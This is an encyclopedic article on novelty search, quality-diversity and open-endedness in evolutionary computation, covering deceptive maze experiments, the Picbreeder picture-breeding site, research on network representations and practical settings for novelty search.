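# Novelty search, quality-diversity and open-endedness: searching without a fixed objective

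## How search by objective works, and what the alternatives change

Novelty search, quality-diversity and open-endedness are approaches to automated search, in which a computer program generates candidate solutions to a problem, tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Most search programs favor candidates that score higher on a single measure and return the best one they find. Novelty search drops the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity methods keep the score but use it to build a collection of different candidates, each scoring as high as possible for its kind. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and meaningful things without a final goal.

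The ideas come from evolutionary computation, which uses the principles of natural selection to solve problems, and from artificial life, which builds simulated worlds where digital organisms evolve. Early experiments used simulated robots in mazes and virtual creatures that had to learn to walk. Large AI companies have since used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret devised with Jeff Clune. According to Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used it to find adversarial prompts (inputs that cause a language model to give unwanted answers) for Llama 3, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for new mathematical results.

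### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and improves it by repeated copying, alteration and testing. The account that Eiben and Smith give in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a review from 2015, begins with the choice of a representation, a data structure that can stand for any possible solution. For an antenna this might be a list of lengths and angles. The encoded candidate is the genotype, and the antenna that the list describes is the phenotype. One pass through the loop then runs as follows:

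1. The program selects parents from the population, usually with a preference for high scores.
2. It varies their genotypes. Mutation changes some values of one parent at random; recombination, or crossover, mixes values from two or more parents.
3. It evaluates the offspring: it builds or simulates each phenotype and gives it a score.
4. It selects which parents and offspring go forward to the next generation.

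The score in the third step comes from the objective function, also called the fitness function. It measures how good a candidate is, and the goal of the search is to raise it. Eiben and Smith point out that only the fitness function and the translation from genotype to phenotype depend on the problem. Selection depends only on fitness, so one can change the goal of the search by replacing the score and leaving most of the program as it is.

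The method assumes that similar candidates have similar fitness, which Eiben and Smith call the heredity principle. If that holds, small random changes to a good candidate will sometimes produce a better one, and the population improves over time. The program needs only a way to test candidates, not a formula for the problem, so the method suits problems that engineers can simulate but cannot solve on paper. It has produced working hardware, including an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. It is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and Eiben and Smith prefer to call these algorithms "approximizers" rather than optimizers.

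Neuroevolution uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good values for a neural network's connection weights, and in some versions for good wiring as well. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presented the best-known method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations.

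### Local optima, deception and stepping stones

A local optimum is a candidate that scores better than anything a small change could turn it into, although better candidates exist elsewhere. Mouret and Clune (2015) write in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that, on hard problems, the search has to cross a valley of low-performing candidates to find a better optimum. Selection for high scores removes those candidates.

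*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To free the fingers, a person must first push them together, even though this seems to trap them more firmly. Pulling them apart looks like progress but achieves nothing. An objective function that measured how far apart the fingers are would therefore give the push a bad score. Researchers in the field call the pushed-in position a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate candidate from which the search can reach a solution, whether or not the candidate itself scores well.

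Their main test case builds the same trap into a maze. A neural network steers a simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that register the direction of the goal. NEAT has to find a network that drives the robot from the start to the goal within a fixed time. The fitness function is

f = b_f − d_g

where d_g is the distance between robot and goal when the time runs out, and b_f is a constant that keeps the score positive. Without obstacles in the way, this score would rise steadily as the robots got better. The maze, however, contains dead ends that lead close to the goal. A robot that drives into one of them scores well. A robot that sets off along the open route and covers only part of it may finish farther from the goal, and then it scores worse. Selection discards its network and goes on breeding from the networks that drive into the wall.

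How much harm this does depends on the maze. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with this fitness function 40 times on each of two maps and compared the results with runs that used random scores. On the easier map, the fitness function led to a solution in all 40 runs, against 21 of 40 with random scores. The objective helped overall on this map, even though it misled the search in places. On the harder map, where the search must first explore areas of much lower fitness, the fitness function led to a solution in three runs and random scores in four, so the objective no longer helped.

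Researchers call this deception, but they disagree about its meaning and importance. Under David Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerns crossover, a problem is deceptive if combining small genetic building blocks fails to lead to the best solution. Lehman and Stanley more loosely call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Their definition is easy to apply, but only after a search has failed, and a poor encoding or poor settings can also cause the failure. The choice between methods depends on a narrower case, in which following the gradient of the objective (the direction in which the score rises) leads the search away from the solution. Opinions vary widely on how common this is. Lehman and Stanley cite researchers who think that the field overrates deception, and one who concluded that every challenging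 problem contains some.

Conventional search has its own remedies. One is fitness sharing, which makes similar candidates divide their reward, so that crowding on a single peak loses its advantage. Another is to replace a hard goal with a series of easier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, give the example of a simulated two-legged robot. In early attempts it always falls, so the score does not reflect improvements in how its legs swing, and trainers first suspend it from a string. This works when the designer already knows the intermediate goals. Lehman and Stanley suggest that these become harder to name in advance as the final goal becomes more ambitious. They present this as a rule of thumb, not a measured result, and it is their main reason for wanting a reward that does not depend on knowing the intermediate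 goals.

### Genotype and behavior

A search that rewards difference needs some feature on which to compare candidates. Comparing genotypes may be good enough for simple problems, but it works poorly for neural networks because different genotypes can encode the same function. Stanley and Miikkulainen give the example of a network with three hidden units, A, B and C, which can appear in the genotype in six different orders. All six networks compute the same function. With n hidden units there are n! orders, or more than 3.6 million for ten units. These duplicates also disrupt crossover. Combining the order A, B, C with the order C, B, A can yield C, B, C, which lacks A, one of the three units both parents had.

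Networks with very different wiring can steer a robot into the same corner. *Quality Diversity* (2016), an article meant to give the field a common framework, uses the term genetic aliasing for different genotypes that produce the same behavior. A program that rewards genetic variety may therefore fill its population with different genotypes that all fail in the same way.

The methods here compare candidates mainly by what they do. Eiben and Smith note that robots add a step to the usual chain from genotype to phenotype to fitness. The genotype determines the phenotype (the robot's body and controller), the phenotype produces behavior in some environment, and the behavior determines the fitness. A program compares behaviors using a behavior descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate does. This is also called a behavior characterization, measures or features. In the maze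 experiment, the descriptor has two numbers, the coordinates of the robot's final position. All the values a descriptor can take make up the behavior space. Some descriptors include properties of the body. For a search among robot designs, Mouret and Clune suggest height, weight and energy use per meter.

Describing each network by the robot's end position makes the problem much smaller. NEAT can always add another node, so the number of possible networks is unlimited, but every one of them leaves the robot somewhere inside the walls, where the number of clearly different end positions is modest. Lehman and Stanley use this to answer the obvious objection that searching for new things with no goal would amount to trying everything.

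The step also works in only one direction. A program can run a network and record where the robot stops, but it cannot start from an unvisited corner of the maze and work out which network would drive the robot there. Mouret and Clune remark that their algorithm would be unnecessary if a program could move directly through the feature space, because it could then go through that space point by point. Instead, the search has to alter genotypes and observe which features result.

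### Novelty search, quality-diversity and open-endedness

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008, at a conference on artificial life, and published the full account in 2011. They kept the evolutionary loop and changed the score. A candidate scores high when its behavior is far from that of its nearest neighbors among current and stored candidates. A two-legged robot that falls over in a new way scores well even if it gets no farther than before. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, staying upright for a moment is one of the few new things left to do. On the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop. The result does not affect which candidates reproduce.

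Quality-diversity began with an attempt to evolve virtual creatures with many kinds of body. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, saw that searching only for new bodies might produce creatures that could not move. They therefore added a second reward, for outperforming the creatures most similar in body, so that a heavy creature no longer had to outrun a light one. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in a preprint of April 2015, divides the behavior space into cells and stores the best candidate found so far in each. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) named this family of methods that July, in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*. These methods still use the objective to measure quality, but only to compare candidates of the same kind. Older methods could also return several good solutions, by looking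 for separate peaks of the fitness landscape. Quality-diversity, as Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain, tries to fill the whole behavior space, including regions that contain no peak.

Research on open-endedness predates both novelty search and quality-diversity. In the 1990s, artificial life researchers built worlds with no objective beyond survival and reproduction, no score for good designs and no finished state. They hoped evolution in these worlds would keep inventing, as it has on Earth. In Tierra (1992), self-replicating programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer, and parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them. In PolyWorld (1994), simulated agents began to flock and forage without being programmed to. According to Lehman and Stanley, however, innovation in both worlds eventually slowed. Geb, a later system, passed a statistical test for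 open-ended evolution but still fell far short of the diversity in nature.

Novelty search was partly a response to this record. Many artificial life researchers concluded that the simulated worlds needed more detail, but Lehman and Stanley considered the production of new forms central to open-endedness and rewarded it directly, so that the idea could also be applied to ordinary engineering problems. They acknowledged that open-endedness is more commonly taken to require a continuing supply of adaptive traits, which is a stronger requirement than novelty, and researchers still define the term in different ways.

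A designer who removes the goal from the score still has to choose what to measure. In their first paper on novelty search, Lehman and Stanley wrote that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". For the maze, they recorded where each robot ended and ignored how it got there, because the task was to reach a place. Had they recorded the number of turns instead, the same algorithm would have rewarded robots for making a new number of turns. The framework in *Quality Diversity* treats every part of the behavior space as equally important, but the experimenter selects the features that make up that space.

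## Deciding whether to drop the objective

The designer of a search first has to decide whether candidates should compete for a score that measures progress toward a goal. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that they should not when the goal is ambitious. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) makes the case for general readers. The argument has three premises:

1. Most stepping stones to an ambitious goal do not resemble the goal.
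2. An objective function rewards candidates for resembling the goal.
3. A search keeps the candidates that it rewards and discards the rest.

A search with an ambitious objective therefore tends to discard the stepping stones it needs. Stanley and Lehman conclude that such a search will probably fail. They recommend keeping candidates that are new or interesting in their own right.

The first premise is true of only some problems. On the easier of the two mazes, following the objective worked every time. The recommendation also needs its own evidence. Woolley and Stanley (2011) point out in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that we can't assume in advance that closeness to the goal picks out useful stepping stones. The same caution applies to novelty and human taste. Much of the evidence that taste can pick them out comes from a website for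 breeding pictures.

### Breeding pictures on Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where users bred pictures. A user picked one or more they liked from a set of 15, and the program altered and combined those to make the next 15. Users could publish the result, and anyone else could continue from there. By May 2012 the site held over 8,000 published pictures (Woolley, 2012, *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*).

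The genotype of each picture is a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns a brightness or color. The program draws the picture by running the network once for each point. The neurons compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians (bell curves). A Gaussian of x has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron can make the left and right halves of a picture match. A sine can produce repeating stripes. NEAT evolves these networks, starting from one hidden node and five connections.

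The best-known example in Stanley and Lehman's book is a picture of a car that descends from a picture of an alien's face, whose round eyes became the wheels. Woolley counts 106 generations in its ancestry. A picture known as the Skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors resemble a crescent, a donut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley conclude that users chose these ancestors for their own appeal, since none of them suggested a skull. They also report that beginners with no picture in mind often found an appealing one within 10 to 30 generations, usually by continuing from someone else's work. Users who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly had little success.

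### Setting old discoveries as targets

These lineages show that a stepping stone can look nothing like what it leads to, but not whether a search aimed at the skull would also have found it. Woolley and Stanley tested this using six Picbreeder pictures of varying complexity as targets. They kept the software, the kind of network and most of the settings the same, but replaced the human user with a fitness function that measured how closely a candidate matched the target.

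The function compares the gray value at each of 128 × 128 points, and the differences between neighboring points. For a feature with value c in the candidate and t in the target, the mismatch is

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The fitness is 1 − err², where err is the average mismatch over all features. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75, a threshold the experimenters also checked by looking at the pictures. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

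| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations on Picbreeder | Generations as a target | Connections on Picbreeder | Connections as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The figures for targets are averages over the successful runs only. Of the 120 runs, 26 succeeded, and no run succeeded on the three hardest pictures. The fitness function could still guide a smaller search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple picture and left only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

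They explain the failures by comparing two routes to the Eye. On Picbreeder, a single user with no explicit goal reached it in 12 generations, and the pictures from roughly the first seven look nothing like an eye. The one successful run with a target took 4,840 generations and went through pictures that did resemble the eye. They think a more accurate similarity measure would not help, because it would penalize the useful early pictures even more.

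Woolley and Stanley also report that where runs succeeded on the two simplest targets, the networks had two to four times as much structure as the originals. They attribute this to the objective, which rewards small local improvements that each add another piece to the network. But in their pictures of the final candidates, which cover half the runs, the networks have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target. That is far more than the Simple picture needs, and far fewer than the 57 and 75 connections of the original Skull and Butterfly. Network size varies so little with the target that the algorithm's settings may have affected it as much as the objective did.

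The comparison also changed two things at once, adding a target and removing the human. Woolley's later work indicates that the human matters too. In it, people guided a search through a maze while novelty search generated new options for them. The combination found solutions faster, and with simpler networks, than novelty search alone. Picbreeder's success may therefore depend partly on human judgment, which a designer does not get by dropping the objective.

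### Luck, and the users' own goals

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that had already turned out well, which invites the objection that people remember successful lineages and forget the rest. Users saw about 1,100 pictures along the Skull's lineage (74 generations of 15), while each failed run tested as many as 4.5 million. However, the smaller number leaves out all the breeding on the site that did not lead to a skull. The Skull appeared once, and Woolley and Stanley call it "virtually impossible" for a person to breed it again from scratch. Their experiment shows that aiming at the Skull fails, but not that searching without an aim would find it again.

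They reply that finding the same thing again is the wrong test. Natural evolution does not produce the same organism twice in separate lineages, and "once, after all, is enough for nature." They would judge Picbreeder by its steady production of interesting pictures, such as a dolphin, a penguin, a candle and several planets. This standard is reasonable for someone who would be happy with any of these, but it doesn't help someone who needs a skull. It is also hard to apply, because users published only pictures they were satisfied with, so the collection doesn't show how many sessions failed to produce one.

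Another objection is that Picbreeder's users had goals of their own. Woolley and Stanley accept that some did, but reply that users who continued one another's pictures shared no goal, and that those who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating. Their reply addresses fixed targets, but users' preferences still decided what survived at every step. People tend to like symmetry, for example, which turned out to be useful for drawing faces and butterflies. Picbreeder therefore had no final goal, but its users applied a strong and changing standard of selection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tries to recreate the same conditions with vision-language models in place of the users.

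### Inside the networks

Gradient descent can train a network to draw the Skull, the target that NEAT failed to reach. This method repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) first rearranged the Skull's original network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it to draw the Skull. The resulting image looks identical to the original. Without the rearrangement, the training failed. The 2011 failures therefore show only that one evolutionary algorithm could not reach the Skull with one measure of similarity, not that the Skull is out of reach as an objective.

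Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, argue that a fixed target still harms the network's internal representation. They call a representation fractured if the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if features that should be independent affect one another. A representation with both faults is a "fractured entangled representation". Their ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity occurs once and independent features remain separate.

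These differences are visible because the output of any neuron in a CPPN can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network shows a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no clear symmetry before the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the face stays intact, whereas similar changes to the trained network distort the whole picture.

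Kumar and colleagues favor the order of discovery as the explanation. In the Skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, before anything that looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start. But the two networks also differed in that one grew from a tiny network under human selection, while the other began at full size. Kumar and colleagues take the oversized networks from the 2011 experiment as a hint that the absence of a target matters more than the choice of NEAT. This evidence is weak if the experiment's settings also affected the networks' sizes.

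The evidence comes from three pictures, the Skull, the Butterfly and the Apple, all successes from the same website. The comparison relies largely on visual judgment. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to print, aiming to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the full set for others to check. They repeated the training with a more standard type of neuron and got similar results.

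Their extension to large language models is more speculative. It relies on an analogy and on inconsistent behavior, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failing with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that better answers do not show whether the model's internal organization has improved. For the same reason, such mistakes are only indirect evidence about that organization.

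### Follow-ups to the hypothesis

When two networks draw the same picture, their internal organization matters only if it affects something else. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether it affects later learning. They retrained networks on one region of a picture, such as to open the Skull's mouth, then to restore the original, and repeated the cycle 30 times. After each cycle they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks suffered less damage than the conventionally trained ones on four tasks. On a fifth, which was to paint an X over one side of the Skull, every network deteriorated badly.

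The four tasks favored the Picbreeder networks, because Lehman and Stanley had created the altered pictures by changing weights in those networks. They therefore had an image-editing model make two new alterations to the Skull. The Picbreeder networks kept their advantage, but it took longer to appear. The conventional networks began to do worse, as measured by pixel error, only after 26 to 67 cycles. The result supports the claim that internal organization matters, though it comes from the same three pictures and a simple artificial function.

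Later work suggests that good organization does not require dropping the objective. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the fixed target and varied the architecture. When they preserved the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its weights, some of the symmetric, separable features returned. They also pruned a conventional network by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. To test the results, they changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Their pruned networks passed this test for some weights, while networks from three standard pruning methods passed it for none. The benefit appeared only at certain depths, which varied by picture, and the training never recovered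 the organization of the originals.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead of removing it. Their team again includes Lehman and Stanley. A second, small network tries to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first, and the first network minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this pushes the first network toward them. On the Butterfly it produced more symmetric features, although the results depended on the random starting weights and the networks drew the insect's body slightly less well. In a separate test on division modulo 97, a type of arithmetic with remainders, the best version of the method cut the typical training needed to solve unseen problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

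Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 work suggested good representations might require open-ended search, but their own results suggest that a well-chosen addition to an ordinary objective may be enough. A designer who cares about how a network works inside therefore has alternatives to dropping the objective, though none yet reliably matches the Picbreeder originals.

### From pictures to science and society

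*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* applies the argument to invention, research funding and education. One of its examples is the vacuum tube, which engineers developed for radio and other electrical equipment and which later made the first electronic computers possible. A nineteenth-century funder who supported only work that resembled computing would have overlooked the vacuum tube. Because of such cases, Stanley and Lehman criticize using standardized test scores to steer schools and agreement among reviewers to choose research projects.

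Examples like this make the first premise plausible for technology, but they are weaker support for the rest of the argument. Woolley and Stanley could run their search 20 times per target and count the failures, but nobody can rerun the history of computing with a different funding policy. The selection problem is also worse than on Picbreeder. People tell the story of the vacuum tube because computers followed, and they seldom tell stories of curious devices that led nowhere. Comparing the two policies would require knowing how often each kind of research succeeds, which a collection of successes can't show.

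A poor choice is also more serious in research than on Picbreeder, where it wastes a few seconds and a picture that nobody wants today stays on the site for anyone who wants it later. A research project can take years, and a laboratory that closes loses skills that no archive preserves. Funders cannot support every interesting possibility, so if they stop asking whether a proposal serves a stated goal, they must choose by their own sense of what is interesting, which then takes over the role of the objective.

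Stanley and Lehman agree that people reach many goals by aiming at them, and limit their claim to ambitious goals whose stepping stones nobody knows. The Moon landing fits this distinction reasonably well, because the Apollo program could start from rockets that already existed. But it is hard to tell the two kinds of goal apart beforehand, and if a goal counts as ambitious only once attempts to reach it have failed, the claim cannot be wrong. Woolley and Stanley's results show how hard it is to predict which goals a search will reach. One run reached the Eye and none reached the Warp, although the Warp has a smaller network and took only five generations on Picbreeder, compared with 12 for the Eye.

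### Signs for and against keeping the objective

The clearest reason to consider dropping the objective is that repeated runs stall at the same poor solutions and nobody can name better intermediate goals. Searching without an objective also makes sense when many different results would be welcome, as on Picbreeder, or when people will build on the results and need ones that adapt well. It is practical only if trials take few resources and failures are harmless, since most candidates will be useless. The designer also needs another basis for selection that separates promising candidates from trivial ones, which Picbreeder's users provided through their choices.

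A designer who needs one particular result should normally keep the objective, especially if the score improves steadily along a known route or gradient descent can optimize it. The same applies when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. If optimizing the objective works but produces badly organized solutions, changing the architecture or adding a term to the score is a smaller change than dropping the objective.

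A short trial can settle some doubtful cases. The designer runs the search several times with the objective and several times with random scores, as Lehman and Stanley did in the mazes. The objective is worth keeping if it clearly does better than the random scores, but if it does no better, the designer loses little by selecting for something else.

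## Running novelty search

Novelty search changes only the score, so it works with almost any evolutionary algorithm. Lehman and Stanley first built it into NEAT, and later researchers used it with simpler algorithms.

### The algorithm

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, use one of the shortest versions:

1. The program creates a population of random candidates and an empty archive.
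2. It mutates members of the population to produce offspring.
3. It evaluates each candidate and records its behavior descriptor, such as a robot's end position.
4. It pools the population, the offspring and the archive into one reference set.
5. It gives each member of the population and each offspring a novelty score, which is the average distance to its k nearest neighbors in the reference set.
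6. It copies some of the offspring into the archive.
7. It keeps the most novel candidates from the population and the offspring together, discards the rest and returns to step 2.

In the last step, parents compete with their offspring. The program recalculates every score in each generation, so a candidate that was novel when it first appeared loses its place once similar candidates have accumulated. This version uses the archive only to calculate scores, and new candidates descend from the current population.

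The novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, nᵢ), summed from i = 1 to i = k

where nᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor of x and dist is the distance between two candidates in behavior space. Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper prints the sum from i = 0, which gives one term too many for an average over k. Later papers start from 1.

Suppose k is 3 and the descriptor is a robot's end position. The reference set has four points close together, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and one isolated point at (8, 3). Two new robots stop at X = (2, 9) and Y = (9, 3).

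| Stored point | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8.06 | 8.25 |
| (1, 2) | 7.07 | 8.06 |
| (2, 1) | 8.00 | 7.28 |
| (2, 2) | 7.00 | 7.07 |
| (8, 3) | 8.49 | 1.00 |

The three smallest distances for X are 7.00, 7.07 and 8.00, so its score is 7.36. For Y they are 1.00, 7.07 and 7.28, which gives 5.12. Y is as far from the crowded corner as X, but its one close neighbor lowers its average. Novelty search doesn't use the goal's position, so X would still score higher even if the goal were at (9, 4) and a fitness function ranked Y first.

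Lehman and Stanley add a candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 6, X would enter and Y would not. Once X is in the archive, a robot that stops near it, at (3, 9), would score 5.12 instead of 7.39. The reward therefore keeps moving away from places the search has already visited.

The procedure has changed little since then. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same score and a fixed threshold to generate artificial fitness landscapes that differ in the arrangement of their local optima.

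### Results in mazes and on two legs

In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley used a population of 250 and set k to 15. A run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, and a robot that stopped within five units of the goal counted as a solution. They used the same NEAT settings whether the score was novelty, fitness or a random number.

| Task | Measure | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
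| Medium maze | Runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze | Average evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze | Runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | Runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Two-legged robot | Average distance walked | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Two-legged robot | Best distance walked | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

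On the medium maze, the easier of the two, novelty search was about three times as fast as the fitness function. The number of evaluations varied widely (standard deviation 20,447), so a designer should expect some runs to take much longer than average. On the hard maze, the successful novelty runs needed 35,109 evaluations on average. The paper reports three successes for fitness on this maze in one passage and four in a later one, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The end positions show why the two methods differ. Under the fitness function, they cluster around the dead ends near the goal, while under novelty search they cover the maze fairly evenly.

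The two-legged robot is a harder test, partly because the network that controls it receives only two inputs, one for whether each foot is touching the ground. A trial lasts 15 simulated seconds or until the robot falls. The fitness function is the squared distance from the start. The descriptor records how far the center of mass has moved from the start along two axes, once per second, giving 30 numbers in all.

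Across 50 runs with each score, novelty search produced better walkers on average, though its results varied more. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that walked more than four meters, roughly the average for novelty search. In 80% of the novelty runs, the robot moved its legs in a repeating rhythm. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps and gained a little distance before falling.

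Lehman and Stanley regard the comparison as fair because both scores depend on the robot's position. However, the descriptor contains 30 numbers and the fitness function only one, so novelty search had more information about each trial. Squaring the displacements also makes robots that walk far look very different from those that fall near the start. A search for new displacements on an open floor therefore favors walking to some extent, although the score does not explicitly reward it.

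The networks from novelty search were also smaller than those from objective-based search, with about 25 connections against 67 on the medium maze and 88 against 273 for the two-legged robot. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search reaches complex behavior more efficiently. A simpler explanation for the maze result is that NEAT adds structure as it runs, so a search that finishes sooner has less time to add connections. This explains the walking result less well, because that task has no goal at which a run can stop early.

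According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 using a different evolutionary algorithm, which started from random network structures and lacked NEAT's mechanism for protecting genetic variety. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, and novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. The second result fits Lehman and Stanley's acknowledgment that novelty search does not reward refining a solution after finding it. They suggest using an ordinary objective to tune its most promising candidates.

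### A maze without outer walls

Novelty search depends heavily on limits in the task, as the result on the altered maze shows. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, not significantly better than the two successes with the fitness function.

In the closed maze, robots soon use up the end positions that are easy to reach. To stop somewhere new, a robot then has to get around a wall, which it must also do to reach the goal. Outside the maze, a robot can keep finding new places to stop by driving off at slightly different angles. It learns nothing about walls this way, which is why novelty search failed when robots could leave the maze. Lehman and Stanley expected similar trouble in pattern classification, where nothing like walls or gravity restricts what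 a program can do. Other researchers have since used novelty search to evolve classifiers and clustering programs.

One remedy is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce. For the open maze, a designer could require that the robot finish inside the original boundary. Robots that drove off into the empty area would then earn nothing, so they would again have to get around the walls to score. Lehman and Stanley tested the general idea in two maze experiments in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). Novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

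The criterion has to be easy enough for some early candidates to pass. If every candidate fails, they all score zero and selection becomes random. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), describe a solution from research on game content. The program keeps failed candidates in a second population and scores them by how close they come to passing.

Another version raises the required fitness during the search. It gives a score of zero to every candidate whose fitness is below the current generation's median and ranks the others by novelty. When Gomes and colleagues tested it on six mazes, it did better than plain novelty search on two mildly deceptive mazes but worse on two highly deceptive ones. They suspect that deception caused the failures. A criterion based on fitness removes robots that have to move away from the goal before they can reach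 it, so it can bring back the problem that novelty search was meant to avoid. A fixed criterion that excludes only useless behavior carries less of this risk, but the designer has to know which behavior is useless.

### Choosing the settings

Most users copied Lehman and Stanley's settings without testing them. Gomes and colleagues therefore compared the main alternatives on their six mazes, using NEAT with a population of 200 and running each setting 30 times per maze. They measured how often a run solved the maze and how evenly its candidates covered 100 equal regions. The mazes differ in how deceptive they are and in how much of the space a robot can ignore on its way to the goal, from about 30% in the original hard maze to 99.5% in an open one. Because all six use the same robot and two-number descriptor, the results are good starting values rather than general rules.

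A small **number of neighbors** (k) makes the score depend on a candidate's immediate surroundings. In the example above, k = 1 gives X a score of 7.00 and Y a score of 1.00. With k = 5, which includes every stored point, the scores are 7.72 and 6.33, and Y's close neighbor hardly matters. Gomes and colleagues tried six values from 1 to 199. The best range depended on the archive: 15 to 100 for an archive of the most novel candidates, 5 to 100 for a random archive, and 5 to 15 with no archive. The usual value of 15 was the best or not clearly worse than the best in all three cases. Averaging over the whole population without an archive gave the worst results of any novelty setting.

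*Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (2023) proves that replacing one stored point changes a novelty score by at most W/k, where W is the greatest possible distance between two points in behavior space. A larger k therefore makes scores more stable. In a square 10 units wide, W is about 14.1, so the limit is 4.7 for k = 3 and 0.94 for k = 15. An unbounded space has no such limit. However, the maze results suggest that a very large k smooths away the local differences the search needs, especially when there is no archive.

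**Admission to the archive.** Lehman and Stanley's program adjusts the novelty threshold for admission as it runs. It raises the threshold by a fixed percentage if too many candidates have entered recently and lowers it if none have. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) points out that users often overlook the effect of these adjustments. A low threshold produces a large archive, which registers smaller differences between behaviors but makes each score slower to compute.

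A random archive needs no threshold, because the program adds a few offspring from each generation regardless of their scores. Lehman and Stanley proposed this in 2010, arguing that storing only highly novel candidates might discourage the search from returning to areas that deserve more exploration. Gomes and colleagues found that the random archive covered the mazes more evenly for every value of k and reached the highest success rates. They also varied the number of candidates admitted per generation from 2 to 14 and found no significant effect on success. The random archive also has fewer settings.

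The search for neighbors slows down as the archive grows. Lehman and Stanley tried limiting the archive to 250 entries on the hard maze, with each new entry replacing the oldest. All 40 runs succeeded, in an average of 38,324 evaluations, which is not significantly different from the result with an unlimited archive. Gomes and colleagues set no limit, but stored the points in a KD-tree, a data structure that finds near neighbors without checking every point. They report that even large archives then added almost nothing to the running time. In most applications, the simulation takes far longer than the scoring anyway.

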